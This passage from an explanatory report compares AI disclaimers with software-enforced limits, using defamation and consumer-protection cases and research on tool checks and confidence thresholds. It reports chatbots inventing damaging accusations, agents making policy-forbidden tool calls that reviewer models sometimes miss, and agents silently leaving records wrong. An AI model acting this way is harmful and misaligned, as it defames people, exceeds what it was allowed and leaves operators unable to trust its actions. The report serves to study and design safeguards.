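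A bank employee might instead have asked ChatGPT whether Walters had ever been accused of fraud and received the same false answer. The employee would have seen the general warning but would have had no complaint to check the answer against, and perhaps no experience of ChatGPT inventing answers. The Georgia ruling does not settle whether the warning would protect OpenAI in that case. A judge would have to decide how far a reasonable person would believe an answer that comes with a standing notice that it may be wrong.

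On the second ground, Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot that it knew would make things up. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. Gibson Dunn, the firm that defended OpenAI, stresses both those efforts and the company's work to warn users. A future claimant with their own expert could make a negligence claim much harder for OpenAI to defeat.

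### Could a disclaimer excuse any falsehood?

If a general warning means that nobody can reasonably take a chatbot's answers as fact, then no answer can be defamatory, however damaging. Goldman, a law professor who thought the lawsuit hopeless, makes the same point. The warning also does not help the person a false answer accuses. Walters was not using ChatGPT and could not check the answer before Riehl read it.

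*Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the US think tank AEI, defends the ruling, arguing that it encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to verify what a chatbot produces. Walters could sue a newspaper if it printed the false accusation.

There is an incentive to verify, but the incentive to reduce errors is weaker than the article suggests. A warning costs almost nothing, while making a model more accurate is expensive. A company that can win on the first ground with a warning alone does not need to show that it worked on accuracy. That work helps the company only on the second ground, which a court may never reach. Many false answers also do harm without making the news, for instance when an employer quietly rejects an applicant.

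The ruling in *Walters v. OpenAI* comes from a state trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it, and the judge tied the reasoning to a reader in Riehl's position. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) adds that the argument may weaken as chatbots improve. The more people trust chatbots at work, the harder it becomes to maintain that a reasonable user does not take their answers as fact. Better models could therefore make a company's old disclaimer less useful to it.

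Warnings are also at issue outside defamation. In a San Francisco lawsuit, a business owner blames ChatGPT for faulty legal guidance. Schrager reports in *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* that, according to one expert, the issues will include whether ChatGPT gave warnings and whether they were sufficient. A disclaimer is a fairer defence here than against someone like Walters, because the person who relied on the answer also saw, or should have seen, the warning.

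### Later cases against Google

A German court has rejected an argument close to the one that helped OpenAI. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, though none of the sources Google cited made that connection. According to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's commentary, Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves. The court answered that a confident, self-contained summary is a statement by Google, and that Google is responsible for it even if a diligent reader could disprove it.

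The two courts applied different laws to different products, so the rulings do not strictly conflict. The Georgia judge considered what one well-informed reader would have believed. The Munich court considered text that Google had placed above its search results, where anyone might read it. Under the Munich court's reasoning, adding "AI can make mistakes" below a summary that otherwise reads as fact would do little to help a company. Mistral's argument that hallucination is common knowledge would probably not have helped much there either.

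An English court might reach the same result as the Georgia court, but for a different reason. Tedone explains that a claimant in England and Wales must show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult when only one person saw the statement and did not believe it. A court applying this test would reject a claim like Walters's without giving the disclaimer any weight, but a false answer that many people believed could still lead to liability.

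The next US test may come from Delaware, where the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google. According to the complaint, Google's AI tools produced 22 false statements between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and a shooting. On 24 July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, notes Google's argument that its AI tools come with a disclaimer, but the complaint does not mention one. Google accepted, for the motion to dismiss, that AI output can be defamatory. At this stage a Delaware judge takes the complaint's factual claims as true and decides only whether the claimant could conceivably win, so the disclaimer remains untested.

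Starbuck's case avoids several weaknesses in Walters's. He first complained to Google publicly in December 2023, and the company's lawyers received written complaints in the summer of 2025, before the statements he is suing over. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known about the false answer. Starbuck also says that a person who approached him seemed to believe one of the accusations. If a court accepts that account, Google will find it harder to argue that its warnings kept readers from taking the output as fact.

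Starbuck's complaint puts the number of people who received false statements at 2,843,917, a figure that came from Google's own AI. Google objected that the figure is unreliable, since Starbuck is complaining that the AI makes things up about him. According to Claims Journal (2026), his claim that Google deliberately biased the system against him also came from the chatbot, and the judge left that question for later.

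In *Wolf River v. Google*, a Minnesota solar company says customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI falsely described a lawsuit against the company. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, covers the case, which went back to a state court in January 2026. The cancelled contracts would be a loss, which Walters admitted he had not suffered. They would also be evidence that readers believed the output despite any warning that accompanied it.

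### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company that puts a chatbot on its website may be legally responsible for what the chatbot tells customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply included a link to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but the airline refused.

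British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for Moffatt in February 2024, finding that Air Canada had negligently given him inaccurate information. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

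The airline had also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not. Companies that defend a wrong answer by pointing to correct information elsewhere, such as on a policy page or in a model card, will probably get the same response. The Italian authority took a similar view of warnings that DeepSeek and Mistral had left in their terms or help pages.

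The case leaves open whether a clear warning beside the chatbot would have worked. Air Canada referred to the terms of its tariff but did not give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. A sentence such as "this assistant cannot confirm fares or refunds, so check the fare rules before you buy" might have changed the result, because Moffatt would have known which answers to distrust and where to look. A general notice about mistakes would have been a weaker defence, since customers use such an assistant to avoid reading the rules. The ruling does not bind other courts, but PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for this kind of error.

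### Claims that a system is more accurate than it is

Companies can also mislead users by publishing inflated performance figures. US regulators have pursued such claims under ordinary laws against deceptive advertising, which apply without any AI-specific rule.

In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this and similar figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to explain the meaning and calculation of any such figure it advertised, or to have an independent auditor check the figure. It also agreed to tell customers about the product's known limitations and potentially harmful uses.

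A rate that low is very hard to prove. If reviewers find no severe errors in n summaries, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. To support the claim, they would need

n = 3 / 0.00001 = 300,000

summaries without a single severe hallucination. One error would push the requirement higher. The result would also depend on what counts as "severe", which is why the duty to define the measure is probably the most useful part of the settlement. A hospital that knows the definition and the size of the test can judge the figure for itself.

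The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was 53% accurate in independent tests on general writing, which is close to guessing when half the texts come from AI. The underlying model's developer had trained it on academic writing, so Workado had in effect failed to disclose that the tool might not work on other kinds of text. Under the FTC's final order of August 2025, Workado may not make accuracy claims without reliable evidence, must keep that evidence, and had to notify customers about the settlement.

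An earlier order went further and required a limitation statement. DoNotPay had promoted its service as a "robot lawyer", but the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the output was as good as a human lawyer's. In a settlement finalized in February 2025, the company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limitations of its legal features. The warning came years after some of them had relied on the service, but unlike a new website banner, it went directly to the people affected.

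A disclaimer is a poor defence against a charge of false advertising. Under the FTC's advertising guidance, small print can clarify a claim but cannot make a false one lawful. Adding that results may vary would not have excused Workado's claim of 98% accuracy.

### What authorities can check and what they seldom test

A regulator can use screenshots to establish in a few minutes whether a warning exists, which language it is in, how large it is and how many clicks a user needs to reach it. With these checks, a small company knows exactly what to do, and the regulator can treat every company alike. They also revealed a real fault at DeepSeek, whose notice was in English and therefore useless to anyone who could not read the language.

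In the DeepSeek and Mistral decisions, the authority concluded that the new measures would let consumers make informed choices. It based this on the text and design of the banners and cited no tests with users to show whether people understand the warnings and act on them. Experiments on similar reminders have had mixed results, so the conclusion may be right for some users and wrong for many others.

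Courts similarly overlook that readers often forget warnings and don't try to verify a chatbot's answers. In *Walters*, the judge had evidence about only one reader, who had not believed the answer, and otherwise reasoned about a hypothetical reader who remembers the warnings and tries to verify what a chatbot produces.

In US advertising cases, lawyers use consumer surveys called copy tests, which show people an advertisement and ask what they took from it. A regulator could ask a chatbot company to test its warning banner the same way, then give people a mix of right and wrong answers and count how many of the wrong ones they check. A test that showed 200 people the old warning and 200 the new one could detect a rise in checking from 30% to 45%, but probably not to 33%. DeepSeek had 120 days to report on its promises, which would have been enough time for a test of that size.

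## How software enforces a limit

Software enforces a limit by inspecting a request, an action or an answer and blocking it if it breaks a rule. Developers mainly use five kinds of enforced limit.

| Kind | What the software inspects | Check | Result | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | The values in a request | Each value has the right type, is in range and is on any list of allowed values | The request runs or returns an error | A valid value that is wrong for the task passes, such as March instead of May |
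| Permissions and allow-lists | A proposed action and who wants to take it | The rules allow this caller to take this action | The action runs, fails or waits for a person's approval | The permission is broader than the task needs |
| Abstention | An answer and its confidence score | The score reaches a minimum | The system gives the answer or holds it back | A wrong answer has a high score |
| Output filter | The finished text | The text has no forbidden pattern, and no classifier flags it | The text appears, or the software blocks, edits or labels it | The filter misses some bad text and blocks some harmless text |
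| Isolation | Any attempt to reach an outside system | A connection exists | Without a connection, the attempt fails | Someone leaves a connection open by mistake |

Input validation takes the least effort of these methods and is often the most reliable. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate every tool input, and a tool's schema can handle some of that validation. The stock-price tool's description, which Hasan and colleagues reproduce, lists 13 valid intervals in prose. If the developer moved that list into the schema, software could reject a request for an unlisted interval, such as ten minutes, before running the tool.

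An agent can still make mistakes with the actions it is permitted to take. For example, an agent with permission to issue refunds can refund the wrong customer. An MCP server can limit the damage by listing only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, so an agent that may only read invoices never receives the description of the tool that creates them. The MCP specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

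How reliably an output filter works depends on the rule it enforces. Software can match a list of forbidden words exactly, but a ban on hateful speech needs a trained classifier, which will sometimes be wrong (Baracaldo, 2026, *From Alignment to Access Control*).

Isolation requires no judgement about content. Land registers in Bangladesh contain personal data and may not leave government offices. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads them on a workstation inside the office, using one consumer graphics card. Keeping the data inside did not reduce accuracy. After training on about 41,000 index pages, the small local model scored 95% on pages from new villages, compared with 79% for Claude Opus 5.5, the best commercial model in the test.

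### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a constraint

Developers also write limits into the prompt, for example by telling a model never to cancel a non-refundable booking. This is quick and can cover any rule that fits in a sentence, but the model can still break it. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, and considers such instructions useful as guidance but thinks developers should not rely on them where code could check the rule.

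Putting a policy in a model's prompt reduces violations but does not eliminate them. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in more than 98% of the test's threat episodes when it had not seen the policy, and in 13% to 15% when the policy was in its prompt. Even the lower rate is too high for a bank's payment limit. A second model that reviews each call can fail too. In the main test, forbidden calls went through in about 17% of threat episodes with GPT-6-luna as the reviewer and 10% with Haiku 4.5.

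Models also struggle when instructions accumulate over a conversation. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested 14 models on tasks with many instructions spread over several turns. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed every instruction on 48.4% of the tasks that software could grade, and the average was 25.1%.

Sometimes a model has a rule but lacks the facts to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents that had their organisation's general rules but not such facts. The rules reduced violations from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases. Code would need the same facts. For instance, a check against sending confidential files to outsiders requires a record of which files are confidential. If that record is missing, a programmer writing the check will find out, but someone writing the rule into a prompt may not notice.

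*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) compares prompts and code as ways to enforce limits in a simulated airline. The agents' prompt contained the airline's policy, but their tools carried out any well-formed request, so the cancellation tool would cancel a booking even if the policy forbade it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any error message, so an operator reading the log would have seen nothing wrong.

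The researchers then added four checks in code, which read the database before each change and could reject the change and give a reason. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat gave almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a small test that the researchers did not repeat.

Even with the checks, GPT-4o mini failed more than half of the tasks, because blocking a wrong action does not supply the right one. Nearly all of the gain came from one check, on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another check was right only 5% of the time. A check applies its rule the same way every time, so a badly written rule will consistently block good requests. Developers therefore need to review both what their checks block and what they let through.

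### The 60-day limit as code

The stock-price tool's 60-day limit is a sentence that an agent may overlook. For a version of the tool with a named start date, the developer could turn it into a check on the server:

```
INTRADAY = [1m, 2m, 5m, 15m, 30m, 60m, 90m, 1h]
earliest = today - 60 days

if interval in INTRADAY and start_date < earliest:
    return error("No {interval} prices before {earliest}.
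                  For older dates, request interval 1d and
                  tell the user that the prices are daily.")
```

On 5 December 2026, an agent that requests one-minute prices for 10 March would learn from the software's check that one-minute prices are available only from 6 October, and that it should request daily prices instead. The developer has to write this check in code because a JSON schema, the kind MCP uses, can list the valid intervals but cannot refer to today's date.

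The wording of the error matters as much as the check, because a bare "invalid request" gives the agent no information about what to do instead. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification distinguishes errors in the structure of a request, which a model can rarely fix, from errors in running the tool, which clients should pass on to the model so that it can correct itself. The guidance for developers used to be unclear about which group invalid inputs belonged to. The MCP proposal *input validation errors as tool execution errors* puts them all in the second group, partly to reduce failed retries.

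The last part of the message is only an instruction. The check prevents the agent from getting one-minute prices from March, but the agent may present the daily price without mentioning the substitution. The server could make this omission less likely by labelling the data it returns as daily.

The check also enforces the developer's number even when it is wrong, and 60 days is wrong for several intervals. When the limit is only stated in the description, an agent can still request hourly prices from March and get them. Once code enforces the limit, every such request fails. A separate maximum for each interval would fix this, but the developer would have to keep the numbers up to date.

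### Coverage and selective risk

Software can check whether a date falls within a limit, but a misread name can look exactly like a correct one. Developers can handle such errors through abstention, which means withholding any answer whose confidence score is below a threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for trading errors against refusals.

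Two figures describe the result. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

coverage = answered cases / all cases

selective risk = wrong answers / answered cases

Suppose a system reads 1,000 fields and gets 100 wrong. The company sets a threshold that releases 850 fields, of which 34 are wrong.

| | Released | Held back | Total |
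|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 816 | 84 | 900 |
| Wrong | 34 | 66 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

coverage = 850 / 1,000 = 85%

selective risk = 34 / 850 = 4%

The threshold lowers the error rate from 10% to 4%, but it also withholds 84 correct answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on who receives the withheld cases. A clerk who checks the 150 withheld fields will find errors in 44% of them, compared with 10% in a random batch, so the threshold makes good use of the clerk's time. A chatbot user who has no clerk to check the withheld answers loses the 84 correct ones.

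The cost of a mistake matters too. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a scoring rule in which a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and an abstention scores zero. If p is the chance that an answer is correct, answering has an expected score of

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

so the system should answer only when p is greater than τ. At τ = 0.9, a mistake costs nine times what a correct answer earns.

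With τ = 0.9, the rule gives the 1,000 fields a score of 900 × 0.1 − 100 × 0.9 = 0 without a threshold and 816 × 0.1 − 34 × 0.9 = 51 with it. At τ = 0.5, where the penalty for a mistake equals the credit for a correct answer, the threshold slightly lowers the score, from 400 to 391. The threshold removes 84 correct answers and 66 mistakes, so it breaks even when the penalty is 84/66, or about 1.3, times the credit. The ratio is far higher for most companies that process account numbers, but it may be lower for a tool that suggests tags for holiday photos.

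### How well a model's confidence supports a threshold

These calculations assume that wrong answers tend to have lower scores. How well this assumption holds depends heavily on the source of the scores. Alves and Vermeersch compared several sources in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), using a small Gemma model that answered 81% of questions correctly. For each source, they calculated how many answers the system could release while keeping 95% of the released answers correct.

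| Source of the score | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|
| A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 62.1% |
| The best classifier trained only on the text going in and out | 22.7% |
| The average probability the model gave to each token of its answer | 15.4% |
| The same model, asked separately to grade the answer | 0.5% |
| The confidence the model stated with its answer | 0% |

The stated confidence was useless for this purpose even though it was fairly well calibrated. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers scored at 80% are correct. A model that is right 81% of the time would be calibrated if it gave every answer a score of 81%, but no threshold could then separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The Gemma model came close to this, giving only eight different scores across more than 10,000 answers. A supplier that advertises "calibrated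 confidence" has therefore not shown that a threshold will work, and a buyer should ask for the coverage at a given error rate.

The Gemma model has only 2 billion parameters, and nearly all the questions came with a passage containing the answer, so these percentages may not hold for frontier models. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 larger models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. They used the Brier score, the average of

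(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stating 90% scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would expect a score of 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The best models' stated confidence is clearly informative, so Gemma's 0% result should not discourage developers from testing stated confidence. But a company cannot assume that its own model performs this well. Newer models were not always better, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

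Training a separate scorer helps, but the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar questions. Terven and colleagues trained one to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. On trivia questions like those in its training data, the share of questions answered rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the error rate among released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the system scored worse than one that never answered. Alves and Vermeersch saw a similar decline on six unfamiliar datasets. The share of questions their best method could answer at 95% accuracy fell from 62.1% to 20.7%, even after they chose a new threshold. The model itself was also less accurate on those datasets.

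A threshold can work well on a narrow task, as it does in the Bangladeshi land-records system. For each field, the software records the lowest probability that the model gave to any token. If every field on a page reaches 0.99, a person checks the page quickly; otherwise, the page gets a full review. Of the index pages, 52.8% qualified for the quick check, and 99.3% of those were entirely correct (all but 19 of 2,702), compared with 86.8% of all pages.

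The method of calculating the confidence score made a large difference. When Munim and colleagues used the probability of a field's first token instead of the lowest token probability in the field, the score was barely better than chance at telling correct pages from wrong ones, because a misread digit is often not the first. For invoices, *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) combined several signals, including image quality and whether two separate readings of the document agreed. This reduced selective risk, the error rate among accepted outputs, by 70% compared with average token probability.

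Even the land-records threshold is less reliable in some villages than its average suggests. In five of the 15 test villages, fewer than 99% of the pages that passed were correct. Munim and colleagues recommend starting with a stricter threshold in each new village and auditing the pages that pass. A person still looks at every page, including those that pass, and a second person approves every record.

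### Choosing the threshold

The usual method is to run the system on cases with known answers and pick the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate within a set maximum. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes such a rule for invoices, with the threshold chosen on separate data. In practice, the error rate can still exceed the maximum.

Gurram (2026) examined why error rates can exceed the error budget in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, using 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from the text of 800 receipts. One reason is that errors cluster on the same receipt, so the sample contains only about half as much information as its size suggests. Anglin's correction for several fields on one form addresses the same problem. Another reason is that developers sometimes train the score and choose the threshold on the same fields. With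 an error budget of 10%, this produced an average error rate of 12.7% and exceeded the budget in 95% of repeated trials.

Using separate data for the two steps brought the average error rate down to 9.6%, with 31.8% of fields accepted. But the rate still exceeded 10% in nearly half of the trials, because the method controls only the average. A stricter method that treated each receipt as one unit offered a much stronger guarantee but accepted only 6% of fields. A company that promises its customers a maximum error rate should therefore state whether it means an average or a ceiling.

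The figures also depend on how the developer counts errors. Three people checked fields accepted by the more practical method and found only 1.3% wrong. The automatic grading had marked many correct fields as errors, so the threshold had been far stricter than necessary.

Staff time also limits how many fields the system can send for review. If clerks in the example of 1,000 fields have time to check only 100 of the 150 that need checking, the company must hire more people, improve the system or tolerate more errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes writing down the maximum share of documents that staff can review and the maximum error rate. If no threshold satisfies both, the system should not run unattended, and the company may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

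It also counts the errors that clerks miss. If they miss one in ten of the 66 errors held for review, about seven remain. With the 34 that the threshold released, that makes about 41 errors in 1,000 fields, or 4.1%, instead of the 3.4% that perfect checking would leave.

### Which limitations software can enforce

Software can enforce a limit if and only if it can decide, from the facts it has at that moment, whether a case falls within the limit.

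| Limitation | Possible check | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Files above a certain size | Compare the size with the maximum | Exact |
| Prices before a certain date | Compare the two dates | Exact, if the developer has the right date |
| Actions the agent may not take | Look up its permissions | Exact, if the permissions are right |
| Languages nobody has tested | Run a language detector | Good, but weaker on short or mixed text |
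| Handwriting | Run a classifier that recognises it | Good, though the form reader mistook 8 of 400 fields for print |
| Subtle factual errors | Use a confidence score or compare with a source | Partial |
| Poor judgement or flattery | Train or adjust the model, or use another model to review it | Weak |

Software has difficulty enforcing a limit on subtle factual errors because it needs the correct answer to detect them. Sometimes that answer is available, as when an invoice total should equal the sum of its lines, but more often the developer is using a model because it isn't. Poor judgement is even harder to detect, since two competent people may disagree about whether advice was good. Baracaldo puts flattery in this group. Developers can reduce flattery by adjusting the model's internal activity while it writes, but no method guarantees the result.

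When software cannot check a limit, a developer can sometimes substitute a cruder one that it can check. No code can ensure that a chatbot gives sound advice on medicine doses, but a deployer can block the dose questions that a classifier recognises and refer people to a pharmacist. Like a confidence threshold, this block withholds correct answers along with wrong ones. A written warning may therefore be better where mistakes do little harm and users can easily check the answers.

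### Where the check runs

A check applies only to requests that pass through it. If the stock-price server compares the dates, every agent that calls the server gets the same error. If a developer adds the comparison to one chatbot instead, an agent from another company can still make the bad request.

The same model can have different safeguards in different products. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots' answers to questions about voting. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit behind the test says it got comparable results on the web, so the interface may not explain Claude's errors. Still, companies that build products on that interface need to know which safeguards it includes and which they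 have to add. They can't tell from a system card that describes the safeguards without naming the products they cover.

Developers also have to decide what happens when a check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call proceed in that case, so that a bug would not block legitimate work. That is sensible in an experiment and perhaps for changing a seat, but a hospital would probably want a broken dose check to stop the order.

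### Rules that people and software can both read

A limit is often written in both the documentation and the code, and the two can end up different. If a programmer changes the 60-day maximum to 30 in the code but doesn't update the documentation, agents will keep making requests that fail. One remedy is to record the limit once, in a form that both people and software can use.

Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a format for this. Model cards and system cards describe a system, whereas a policy card sets out what a particular deployment may do. Each rule names who is acting, the action, what it affects, the condition and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation to a person. For the form reader, a rule could look like this:

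```
{
  "id": "AR-HANDWRITING-1",
  "subject": "form_reader",
  "action": "save_field",
  "resource": "applicant_record",
  "condition": "handwritten and not confirmed_by_clerk",
  "effect": "deny"
}
```

A clerk's manager can read this rule, and a program can apply it. The card also records what the system must log and any exceptions, each with a named approver and an expiry date. Another part links the rules to NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, so an auditor could trace a sentence in the documentation to the rule behind it.

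Software can check that a card is complete and consistent, for example that it does not expire before it takes effect. It cannot check whether a rule is wise, or whether "handwritten" will be true for every handwritten field. A rule becomes a constraint only when a separate program applies it. Mavračić also describes the card as guiding the agent, but an agent that just reads the card is only following an instruction. Baracaldo recommends a design long standard in computer security, in which one component intercepts each action, another decides whether the rules allow it, and a third stores the rules. Staff can then change a rule without rewriting the application.

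Organisations with written policies may not want to turn them into software checks by hand. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that converts a policy document into checks on each tool call. Only one of its four steps, extracting the rules, uses a language model. The finished checks run in microseconds without a model, and rely on tool results and what the user wrote, never on the agent's own account of events. The software would still apply an incorrectly extracted rule every time, so someone who knows the policy should read the rules before they take effect.

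## Written and enforced limits compared

Machinery designers deal with hazards in a standard order. They remove a hazard from the design if they can, put a guard around whatever remains, and warn users about any remaining risk. *3-step Method*, a guide from the sensor maker Keyence, lists the steps in the international standard ISO 12100 as inherently safe design, safeguarding, and information for use. The designer of a paper cutter would first look for a blade that cannot reach the operator's fingers, then add a cover that stops the machine when the cover is opened, and only then write a warning label.

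An earlier version of the standard (ISO, 2003) justifies this order by experience. Features built into a machine tend to keep working, whereas guards can fail, people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions.

Chatbot companies don't have to follow the machinery standard, but its three steps fit software well. The form company could remove the hazard by persuading its customers to replace handwritten boxes with tick boxes. It could also hold handwritten fields for a clerk, or just tell the clerk that the software often misreads handwriting. Similarly, an agent with no connection to a payment system cannot pay the wrong person. If it has a connection, a maximum payment limits the damage it can do, while an instruction to be careful still leaves it able to do a lot.

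### When a warning protects the seller

US courts used to give warnings more weight. The Restatements of Torts are summaries of case law that judges often follow. Under the second Restatement, a seller who gives a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", as quoted in In Compliance Magazine. The third Restatement is closer to the engineers' view. A company must design a risk out of its product if it reasonably can, and a warning that leaves much of the risk in place is not enough. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on warnings and dangerous designs, quotes the third Restatement's conclusion that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design".

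FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a Texas case in which the claimant fitted a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim. He had seen a prominent warning against doing so, with a picture of an exploding tyre throwing someone into the air. The tyre exploded and caused him permanent brain damage. Other manufacturers already used a safer design, and the warning did not protect the tyre's manufacturer from liability.

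In Compliance Magazine also quotes a legal textbook that gives sellers an argument. Its author, David Owen, thinks that ignoring a warning should ordinarily defeat a claim if the danger was evident and the manufacturer had no simple way to remove it. Owen and the third Restatement both make the result depend on whether a safer design was available. The form company has a safer design, since its software can hold handwriting for a clerk. A chatbot company cannot yet eliminate hallucination, so DeepSeek's argument to the Italian authority that nobody knows how to do so would be stronger here. That would not excuse the company from using the partial remedies it has.

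The EU is about to apply similar reasoning to software. Its new Product Liability Directive extends the definition of a product to software and, according to the European Parliament, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) describes the definition as including AI systems and software that customers use online.

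The European Union's *Liability for defective products*, adopted in 2024, treats instructions as part of a product's presentation, which courts consider alongside its foreseeable use. Under its preamble, however, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and some misuse counts as foreseeable, such as a lapse of concentration by someone operating a machine. A developer therefore cannot assume that a written warning moves all responsibility to the user.

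The directive will let individuals claim compensation when a bad AI system causes injury, property damage or loss of personal data, but not when the loss is purely financial. A bank could not use it to recover a payment that went to the wrong account because of a misread digit, and an applicant could not use it to claim for a job offer lost through the same kind of error.

### A simple model of warnings and checks

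Suppose a bank has built a chatbot to answer questions about its accounts. Of 10,000 requests, 100 are for tax advice, which is out of scope. The bank could display "Do not use this assistant for tax advice", or it could install a classifier that blocks tax questions. The rates below are invented.

The warning prevents a misuse only if the customer reads it, understands that it applies to the question at hand, and acts on it. Say that 60% of these customers read it, 70% of those readers understand it, and 50% of those who understand it act on it:

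misuses prevented by the warning = 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21

The check only has to detect the case. If it detects 95% of tax questions and wrongly blocks 2% of the others, then

misuses prevented by the check = 100 × 0.95 = 95

legitimate requests blocked = 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

| | Misuses prevented | Misuses left | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 21 | 79 | 0 |
| Check only | 95 | 5 | 198 |
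| Both | 96 | 4 | 198 |

The warning does badly because some people drop out at each of the three steps. Even if everyone who understood it obeyed it, it would prevent only 42 misuses. For the warning to prevent as many misuses as the check, about 98% of the people who reach each step would have to complete it.

But the check blocks 293 requests, of which 198, about two-thirds, are legitimate. A customer who asks when the bank will send the annual tax statement may be refused because the question contains the word "tax". The check prevents 74 more misuses than the warning, so it is worth having if the average misuse does more than about 2.7 times (198/74) as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Bad tax advice probably does that much harm.

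The ratio depends heavily on how common the misuse is. If m is the share of requests that are out of scope, d the check's detection rate, f its rate of false blocks and w the share of misuses that the warning prevents, then

break-even ratio = f(1 − m) / (m(d − w))

If only 10 of 10,000 requests are tax questions, the ratio rises to 27. If 1,000 are, it falls to 0.24, and the check is better even if a misuse is much less harmful than a refusal. To decide whether to use a classifier, developers therefore need its detection rate, its false-block rate, and an estimate of how often people ask for what is forbidden.

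The table overstates the benefit of the warning by assuming that it deters no legitimate customers. If 1% of them misunderstood it and left, the bank would lose 99 legitimate requests. The table also overstates the benefit of the check, because a customer who wants tax advice can reword the question until the classifier misses it. The last row assumes that the two measures fail independently. If the questions that the classifier misses are also the ones that customers don't recognise as tax questions, using both measures will help less than the table shows.

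### Driver assistance with a manual and with a map

Two carmakers handled the same limitation differently. Their driver-assistance systems can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to supervise them and take over when necessary. Such systems have more trouble on roads with crossings and traffic lights than on motorways.

Tesla relied mainly on written limits for the type of road. Autosteer, part of its Autopilot package, was "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways", according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). The owner's manual mentioned limitations on other roads, but drivers could still use Autosteer there.

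General Motors cars enforce the limit on where Super Cruise can be used. The system compares the car's GPS position with a map and works only on compatible roads, according to GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features*. If a driver presses the button on a road that isn't compatible, Super Cruise will not take over the steering. Chevrolet, a GM brand, advertises more than 630,000 miles of compatible roads in North America. The system also needs clear lane markings and good visibility.

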